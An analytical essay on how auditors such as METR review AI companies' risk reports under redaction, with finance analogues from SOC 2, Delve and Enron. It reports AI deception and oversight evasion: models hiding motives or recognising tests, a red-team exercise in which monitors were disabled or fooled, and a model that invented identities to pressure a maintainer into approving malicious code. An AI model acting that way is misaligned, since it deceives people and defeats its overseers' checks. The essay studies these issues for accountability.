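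In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two.

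METR used the same four tests for the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, and it checked the label on each cut as well as the content. One of the four passages Anthropic had marked as intellectual property contained none, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that the label on a cut marked "public safety" should have mentioned operational security. These corrections are small, but they make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing passage by mislabelling it.

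### Marking each cut in place

Anthropic marked every redaction in its 2025 report at the point where the missing text had been. METR thought this was valuable, and confirmed it publicly so that readers would have some assurance that the redactions hadn't affected the rest of the report. An auditor can do the same for any report in three steps:

1. The company gives the auditor the full version and the version it plans to publish.
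2. The auditor compares them and checks that there is a mark wherever they differ, including where the company has replaced text instead of deleting it.
3. The auditor states in its opinion that the marks are complete.

If cuts weren't marked, the company could remove a paragraph about a failed safety test without anyone noticing. If cuts were marked but no auditor checked them, it could mark ten harmless cuts and leave an important one unmarked. When an auditor has confirmed the marks, a reader knows which argument each cut belongs to and roughly how much is missing. An insurer, for example, should probably worry more about three lines missing from the results of a monitoring test than from a section on computing budgets.

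The company could also publish a hash of the full version. A court or regulator that obtained that version years later could then check that the company hadn't changed it.

Redaction marks can't show what the company left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Someone who judged transparency by counting redactions would have rated this report above the one on Opus 4.6, which had five.

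Anthropic also gave METR information about Opus 4.6 in private messages that never appeared in the report. METR indicated where these messages changed its opinion, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information. An auditor should list the important non-public evidence behind its opinion, whether or not that evidence was in the company's draft.

### Cuts that are hard to describe

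A general description of what was withheld is often enough. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed the redactions in a short forum reply: details of METR's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. These descriptions reveal little of the removed material.

Describing some redactions would reveal the secret they protect. Suppose a company has found a way to train models to do most of their reasoning without writing it down, and its rivals don't know that this is possible. An auditor who wrote "the company removed a passage about its method for training models to reason silently" would reveal the most valuable part of the secret. METR had this problem with some of Anthropic's redactions in November 2026.

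The auditor can describe such a cut more broadly, for example as "information about training". It can also leave out the subject and describe only the effect: "One passage that we cannot describe made us less confident in the company's monitoring." An insurer learns from that sentence that it should be more careful, without the auditor revealing much to a rival.

Auditors can also help readers by separating the conclusions that depend on hidden evidence from those that don't. In its 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report", and then agreed, based on redacted information, that the same was true of Opus 4.1. A reader who distrusted METR's judgement could check the first conclusion against the published argument and ignore the second.

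The auditor should also say whether its list of redactions is complete. In the November assessment, METR stated that its table and notes covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some descriptions may have been vague, but readers at least had METR's assurance that no important redaction was missing from the list.

If even describing the effect of a redaction would reveal too much, the auditor can still write "this conclusion depends on evidence we cannot describe". If the company objects to that sentence too, the auditor should withdraw the conclusion, because readers would otherwise assume the published evidence was enough to support it.

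### Different reports for different readers

Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. Accountants already do something similar for data security, with a detailed SOC 2 report for customers and a short public one called SOC 3. For an AI audit, the options include:

| Reader | What they receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators | The full report | They may do nothing about it, and outsiders may never know |
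| Other employees and relevant government bodies | A lightly redacted report | More people could leak it |
| The public | The scope, assurance level and conclusions | Readers can't check the reasoning |
| The public, when an audit covers several companies | Facts without company names | Readers can't tell which company has a problem |

Employees are easily overlooked, but they may be the readers best able to catch mistakes in an audit opinion. An engineer who runs the monitoring system would notice if the auditor had described it wrongly, and may know about a failure that nobody mentioned to the auditor. But a worried employee often lacks a regulator's power to act on what they read.

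Companies may prefer to write the public summary themselves. Brundage and colleagues would allow this if the auditor confirms that the summary is fair, and they suggest arbitration for disputes over redactions. The auditor should check the emphasis as well as the facts, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still put the only serious finding at the bottom.

METR left company names off some of the facts in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. An auditor doing the same might write that "one of the four companies doesn't monitor its agents at night". A legislator could use this to argue for a monitoring rule. A customer of one of the four would learn much less, and the three companies that do monitor at night would share the blame.

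Shlegeris classifies the report as depending only slightly on unstated facts and as deliberately making companies very hard to compare. In his view, comparisons put more pressure on companies to improve but also make it riskier for them to share private information. Leaving out names therefore makes sense for an early study of the whole industry, but an attestation is useful only if readers can tell which company it is about.

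### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argued in September 2026 that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards across the industry. People can't discuss such standards properly until they understand how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She sees three benefits in publishing the evidence:

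1. **Companies can learn from each other.** They need enough detail to copy a rival's method on their own systems and see whether it works. Researchers at AI companies already read each other's papers and risk reports for this purpose, but Cotra finds that these usually aren't detailed enough.
2. **Outside scientists can take part.** They bring a fresh perspective and different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain less than company employees from moving quickly. Cotra expects that standards developed with their help would strike a very different balance between speed and safety.
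3. **Others can judge the auditors.** Published evidence and methods make careless or overly friendly auditors easier to spot.

Cotra concedes that auditors can't publish everything, because they have limited capacity and must allow redactions for intellectual property. She still thinks a careful reader of METR's report on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face can interpret the events about as well as she can.

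Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. An auditor that insisted on publishing everything it read would probably see less, since companies would stop showing it their most sensitive material. The public might then get full evidence only on minor questions.

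Which side is right depends largely on how much judgement it takes to get from the evidence to the conclusion. The claim about agent approvals requires very little. Once the criteria are public, two competent auditors with the same logs should get almost the same percentage, so publishing thousands of log entries would add little. Judging whether catastrophic risk is low is much harder. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence in the November assessment. Other scientists might well have interpreted it differently, so Cotra's argument is strongest for this kind of claim.

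A verdict without its evidence can't provide her first two benefits. A rival can't copy a safety method from it, and a scientist can't offer another interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. The third benefit has a partial substitute. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work in private, and an oversight body could measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would expose careless auditors without publishing secrets, but it would require more experts, who are already scarce, and would miss mistakes that both auditors made.

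The best compromise is for the auditor to publish evidence by default and require a specific reason for each exception. When evidence must stay confidential, the auditor should still publish its method, the main interpretations it considered and any disagreement within its team. These rarely contain trade secrets, and they let outsiders see how close the decision was.

### How much a clean opinion should change a reader's mind

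The value of a clean opinion depends on how often the auditor would give one to a false claim. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's safety claim is true. The auditor gives a clean opinion to 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the claim is true after a clean opinion:

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 92%

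Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 are true, and 665 of those get a clean opinion. Another 60 clean opinions go to false claims.

Now suppose the auditor is friendlier and gives a clean opinion to 80% of false claims:

0.665 ÷ (0.665 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.665 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 73%

The friendly auditor has raised the reader's confidence by only about three percentage points, although its signed opinion might look exactly the same as the strict auditor's. The result also depends on what the reader believed to begin with:

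| Belief before the opinion | After a clean opinion from the strict auditor | After a clean opinion from the friendly auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 34% |
| 70% | 92% | 73% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% |

A sceptic gains the most from a strict auditor and almost nothing from a friendly one. If a reader starts out 70% confident in the claim and thinks the auditor is equally likely to be strict or friendly, a clean opinion raises that confidence to about 82%. Cotra's third benefit is valuable partly because published evidence helps readers work out whether an auditor is strict or friendly.

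A company can also make a strict auditor's clean opinion less informative by hiding failed audits. Suppose the company can hire up to three strict auditors, one after another, and publish only the first clean opinion. If the auditors' errors are independent, a false claim has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean opinion (1 − 0.8³). A reader who was 70% confident in the claim before seeing the opinion should then be about 83% confident, instead of 92%. Readers therefore need to know whether the company could veto the opinion, and whether other auditors started work and never published.

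If the company has to publish every opinion, a second auditor can help. Two clean opinions from strict auditors whose errors are independent would raise the reader's confidence from 70% to about 98%. But if both auditors relied on the same incomplete logs, their errors would not be independent, and the second opinion might add very little.

Nobody knows these percentages for real AI auditors, because people can rarely find out later whether a safety claim was true. Readers can still estimate them roughly from an auditor's past work. If an auditor has never published an unwelcome finding, either its clients happened to make sound claims or it is not very strict.

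### A checklist for readers

Before relying on an opinion, a reader should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly did the auditor conclude, and is the company now claiming something broader?
- Are the criteria public, and are they strict enough for the decision at hand?
- Which of the four opinions is it, or which would it be if the auditor doesn't use those terms?
- How strong is the assurance, and what did the auditor take on the company's word?
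- What did the company refuse to show the auditor, and why?
- Has the auditor confirmed that every cut is marked, and does any conclusion depend on hidden evidence?
- Could the company have vetoed the opinion or quietly ended the audit?
- Has this auditor ever published a conclusion that a company would have disliked?
- Has the opinion expired, or has the company changed something that the opinion depended on?

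## What METR's reviews of AI companies have shown

METR has published conclusions that an AI company would have disliked, most clearly in May and November 2026. Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, spread over a year, show how far confidential access can take an outside evaluator:

| Review | What METR saw | What the public couldn't see | Verdict | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
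| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal critique of it, written answers, calls with staff | Short passages and the written answers | Agreed that risk was very low | Revised its account of how training affected the model's written reasoning |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other materials | Five passages and some private messages | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Gave METR a revised version |
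| May 2026, automated research | Extra internal material | Internal tests and monitoring | Found the conclusion poorly supported, but agreed with it on other evidence | METR expected an update to the public report |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Agreed that risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold | Broadly agreed with METR's findings on research speed, but kept the evidence secret |

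In every review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. This doesn't show whether METR is strict or friendly, because a strict auditor would also have agreed if the claim was true. METR's verdicts on the supporting arguments are more informative, and those verdicts had become much more critical by May 2026.

METR describes its job as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, which is a looser role than an auditor's. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also wants its work to help with companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. Its agreement does not certify that a company is safe, because each conclusion covers only particular models at a particular time, and only some kinds of risk.

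### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

The October 2025 review dealt with the risk of sabotage, in which a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, sets up a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report covered nine ways this could happen, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Its case relied mainly on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

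METR began the review on 20 August and published it ten weeks later, after both documents had gone through several drafts. Besides the full report, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

METR called an issue "significant" if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. The drop suggests that Anthropic fixed a good part of what METR objected to before the public saw either document. It isn't an exact count of corrections, because some of the final issues were new and some of the discussion took place outside the drafts.

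Two of the remaining significant issues were about concealment. Anthropic argued that any effective plan to hide bad motives would have to form without written reasoning, which it considered very unlikely. METR replied that training might teach a model never to mention such motives out of habit, without any plan. Anthropic had privately told METR that training had put limited pressure on the model to hide bad reasoning, which made such a habit more plausible. If Opus 4 could also recognise tests without saying so, its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

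METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and a model of that time might have managed such sabotage at a company that took none.

METR's private questions about training pressure led Anthropic to correct its report. Anthropic later published information on how it had dealt with the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models. Without METR's questions, the public would not have had this information.

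METR still depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. It considered testing the company's monitors on METR's own examples of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR may well have been right to drop it, but it did so on the advice of the people whose monitors it would have tested. Anthropic also reviewed the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, but METR had only an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone.

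When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its own practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The October verdict is therefore good evidence against honest mistakes by Anthropic, but weak evidence that Anthropic did not deceive METR.

METR published separate reviews of Anthropic's original Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February 2026, and of a revision it received on 3 March. METR recommends that readers use its review of the original. Other auditors should also publish a separate review of the original. If an auditor publishes only its review of the corrected version, readers can't see how many mistakes the company first made, so they can't judge how reliable its unreviewed reports are likely to be.

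METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour in Opus 4.6. The model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR had raised the first of these doubts in October. The problem may be too hard to solve in a few months, but an auditor without formal power can only keep reporting it while the company releases more models.

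The May 2026 review covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample and framing, and found that the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which can make a visible difference in a small survey. METR could find that error only because it had more information about the survey than the report's summary gave.

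METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't carry out research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument mostly considered full automation and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before then. This turned out to be the review's most important criticism. By November, METR thought AI was responsible for most of a large speed-up at Anthropic, although AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

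In both March and May, METR's agreement relied partly on the model's record in public use. That record is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it doesn't exist for a new model that a company is deciding whether to release, or for one it uses only internally. An auditor would need better evidence from the company to be as confident about either kind of model.

### Four companies in one report

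In its pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed each company's internal use of AI at one point in time instead of waiting for a new model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This timing avoids one weakness of reviews tied to releases, which can miss a model that a company uses internally for months without releasing it.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. METR considered this better than earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports to the company for approval.

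The pilot was a weaker check on the companies because each could read its private report before deciding what to release, and could silently withdraw at that point. The company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw. The published report is therefore better evidence about the four companies in it than about the industry.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This choice, the silent exit and METR's restraint over redactions are defensible for a first attempt, but all three favoured the companies. As long as reviews are voluntary, METR needs access more than any company needs a review, so it will face the same pressure to favour companies in later rounds.

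METR deserves credit for disclosing these concessions, because readers can take them into account. An auditor that made the same concessions without disclosing them would look more independent. METR wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

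For its November assessment, METR collected evidence inside Anthropic instead of mainly reviewing what the company had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

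According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

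The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks, based on an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR's estimates depend on how it analysed the scores:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
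| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

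Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in the underlying pace. METR also had confidential scores for unreleased models and knew when most employees had started using them, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. This evidence appears in the public report, so outsiders can debate it.

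METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

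In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in keeping with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in May. Even if staff work faster, an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for computing power and may not produce anything useful.

Readers can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others:

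| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark trends and the alternative analyses | Other internal evidence that METR relied on |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Comments and polls from staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
| METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year | Little more than the conclusion | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

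The last conclusion is the most useful for deciding what to do next, but readers have the least evidence for it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but warns that it may not carry over to complex real-world work. This caution applies even more strongly to a forecast whose basis is secret.

Anthropic also withheld information from METR itself. The two had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this gap, which an accountant would call a limitation of scope. The assessment is therefore not evidence of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. METR also disclosed, as a personal conflict of interest, that one member of its team had declined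 a job offer from Anthropic.

### A factor of two, in public and in private

Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, while METR could see that the company considered it an open question.

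This omission matters little to a reader who wants a rough idea of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but a great deal to one who would take precautions once the factor reached two. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, a conclusion that is much harder to reach from the public wording alone.

Anthropic's factor of two refers to how much AI speeds up its research, while METR's estimate of a doubling refers to how much faster the models are improving than before October 2025, for any reason. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period. METR's headline estimate therefore doesn't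 prove Anthropic's August statement wrong, but the private wording shows that the statement was too confident.

Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite than its review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the policy and the assessment.

### The dispute over the November redactions

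METR's table of redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In 2025 METR had applied its four tests for redactions to Anthropic's cuts and found them reasonable. In November, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it may not have voiced every objection.

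Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White gave the same two reasons as McCandlish and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also called the difficulty of verifying those conclusions a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

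Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's first point is strong. Both of Anthropic's reasons are reasons not to publish the evidence, but a committee that kept the material secret wouldn't speed up a rival. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians would struggle to interpret data that left specialists uncertain after weeks of study. It might be better for a second technical team to read the full report and tell the committee whether it agrees with METR. The UK AI Security Institute would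 be an obvious candidate, since it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

Byrne's second point is less convincing, because slowing the spread of techniques that speed up AI research could also protect the public. But Anthropic is poorly placed to be the only judge of that, since the same secrecy protects its lead.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. These positions are compatible because companies would probably stop agreeing to voluntary reviews if every review led to full publication, but a legislature with the power to demand documents doesn't need their agreement.

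The report also fell short of the openness Cotra had argued for six weeks earlier. Outside scientists can judge the benchmark trends for themselves, but not what caused the acceleration or how long it will last.

Anthropic's agreement with METR adds less support than it might seem to, because a finding of rapid acceleration supported the company's public position. Its chief executive had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its successors. METR's own judgment is stronger evidence because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people are less likely to overlook flaws in evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

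### Hands-on tests by METR and others

Reviews of documents can miss weaknesses that appear only when someone attacks a system. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026, a researcher took the place of an AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

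That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in writing that monitors can read. METR had already questioned in its October 2025 review whether a model needs to write anything down to hide a bad motive, so the conclusion may not apply to later models.

The similar exercise by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. A follow-up test would take relatively little work because the evaluators already know which attacks worked. Without one, the public must rely on OpenAI's word that the monitoring has improved since the independent evaluators found it weak.

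The UK AI Security Institute also tests models directly. Anthropic says that in one of these tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A test like this can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to describe in a risk report, but it doesn't establish whether the report's overall argument is sound, which METR's reviews try to judge.

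The two kinds of work can support each other. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had examined an early version of Opus 4. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic let METR ask Apollo what it had observed. METR could then compare Anthropic's account with Apollo's, which is a stronger check than asking Anthropic again.

SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February risk report is closer to METR's work, but it covered only chemical and biological risks. Auditing these risks requires knowledge of biology that METR's staff may not have, so no single evaluator could replace all the others.

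METR works under different terms on different projects. While its team was inside Anthropic, METR published a short assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before the model's release. METR (2026) based the assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model.

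METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's report on the model, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In the November assessment, METR had sole control of its conclusions, and the only change Anthropic could make was to remove non-public information. Both documents carry METR's name, but a reader has more reason to trust the emphasis and wording of the November assessment.

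## How audits with private evidence worked and failed in finance and data privacy

Listed companies publish their accounts every year, and an accounting firm signs a short opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The evidence stays in the firm's working papers, which hold bank letters, contracts, samples of invoices and the auditor's reasoning. Shareholders almost never see these papers. US rules require the firm to keep them for seven years and to make them detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to follow the work.

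Shareholders get the company's accounts as well as the auditor's opinion. The accounts contain many pages of figures prepared under public rules, so an analyst can compare them with last year's or a rival's. Since 2019, auditors of large US companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters", the points that required their hardest judgements, and how they dealt with each one. An AI auditor could describe its hardest judgements in the same way without publishing the evidence. METR's table of important evidence in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came close to this.

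### The accountant's duty of confidentiality

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US professional body, forbids members from disclosing a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent. The main exceptions let an accountant comply with a subpoena or another legal requirement, show papers to colleagues reviewing the firm's work, and answer an ethics investigation.

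US securities law also requires an auditor to report to a company's board if it finds that the company has probably broken the law in a way that materially affects its accounts, and senior managers don't put it right. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC.

A listed company must also announce publicly when its auditor resigns or is dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor states in a letter whether it agrees with that account. By contrast, the four AI companies in METR's early 2026 pilot could all have left without anyone knowing. Unless a law gives AI auditors similar duties, their contracts should specify which authority the auditors may warn, and when.

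### What customers learn from SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

A company that stores its customers' records with a cloud provider usually can't inspect the provider's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type II report contains the provider's description of its system, a written assertion by its managers, and the auditor's opinion with a list of tests and results. The audit criteria are public and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

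Suppose a provider has a rule to cancel a departing employee's access within 24 hours. A Type I report would cover only whether the provider's procedures, as of one date such as 30 June, were designed well enough to achieve this. For a Type II report, the auditor might also examine 40 departures between January and June and find that two people kept their access for a week. The auditor could still give a clean opinion, but a customer who reads the results can ask what those two people could have accessed.

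A SOC 2 report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system, including customers, prospective customers, business partners and some regulators. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which covers the same subject. However, according to Bourke's *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (2016), it leaves out the auditor's tests and results and describes the system in less detail. A SOC 3 reader would therefore not learn about the two late cancellations.

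Even the longer report has gaps that a customer can miss. The AICPA lets a provider "carve out" its own suppliers, so a report on a payroll service might exclude the cloud company that stores the payroll data. The provider also chooses which criteria beyond security the auditor examines, so a customer worried about privacy could receive a clean report that doesn't cover it.

### Hundreds of reports with the same conclusions

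Many companies want a SOC 2 report mainly because a contract requires one, and software vendors now promise one within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they refer customers to firms that can sign the report. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, one experienced examiner complained of reports so alike that any five would differ only in the client's logo. The article also warns that rushed examiners may rely too heavily on asking the client questions, which is the weakest way to test a control.

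A much more serious accusation followed in March 2026. An anonymous customer of the compliance start-up Delve, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company had been writing the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms had simply signed them. The main evidence was a set of draft reports exposed through a spreadsheet that anyone could open:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software.
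- All 259 Type II reports had identical tests and conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict although the customer had not yet described its system.
- Someone had typed "g" in place of a company's name and other details, and the resulting draft still included an auditor's report.

The reports' conclusions are harder to explain than their shared wording, which proves little because honest firms use templates too. All 259 Type II reports stated that there had been no significant changes to people or their responsibilities during the period, which deepdelver gives as three months. Even if each company had a 95% chance of going three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did would be about 2 in a million (0.95²⁵⁹), assuming the companies were independent.

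Delve denies the allegations. The Tech (2026) reported that Delve's founders called them a smear campaign based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. It also reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve. One client told deepdelver that Delve had defended its drafts on a call by saying they were just a starting point. That defence depends on auditors having rewritten the drafts after doing their own tests, but deepdelver compared drafts with final reports that several customers had published and found no differences in the auditors' text. An investigator could settle the question by checking the auditors' working papers for records of tests.

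Restrictions on who may read SOC 2 reports make this kind of copying hard to notice. A customer normally sees one report on one provider, and it looks tailored because it includes the provider's name and network diagram. The copying becomes visible only when someone compares many reports, which in this case required a leak.

The AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work to compare a firm's SOC 2 engagements with one another. Under guidance described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, will often compare about five of them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. This should catch crude copying, but a firm could avoid detection by varying the text, and the check doesn't cover firms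 that never joined the review programme. The AICPA also said in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and would refer any unlicensed auditors to state authorities.

AI audits could face a similar problem if customers or insurers demand them, because an AI company that only needs a document to show has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is keeping audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise". A partial defence would be to let a single reviewer read the confidential reports that each auditor writes for different AI companies.

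### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave a partnership off its books if an independent investor controlled the partnership and put at risk money worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets.

In 1997 a partnership called Chewco bought half of an investment fund that Enron ran. Chewco needed about $11.4 million of outside money to meet the 3% rule, but the fund supplied $6.6 million in cash to protect the lender. More than half of the outside money was not at risk, so Enron should have included Chewco in its accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later told Congress that Enron had not shown it the side agreement about the cash.

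Andersen knew much more about a later group of partnerships called the Raptors. They promised to pay Enron if some of its investments lost value, which let Enron avoid reporting the losses. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the Raptors could not pay if the investments and the stock fell together. Enron's chief financial officer also ran the partnership that had invested in the Raptors.

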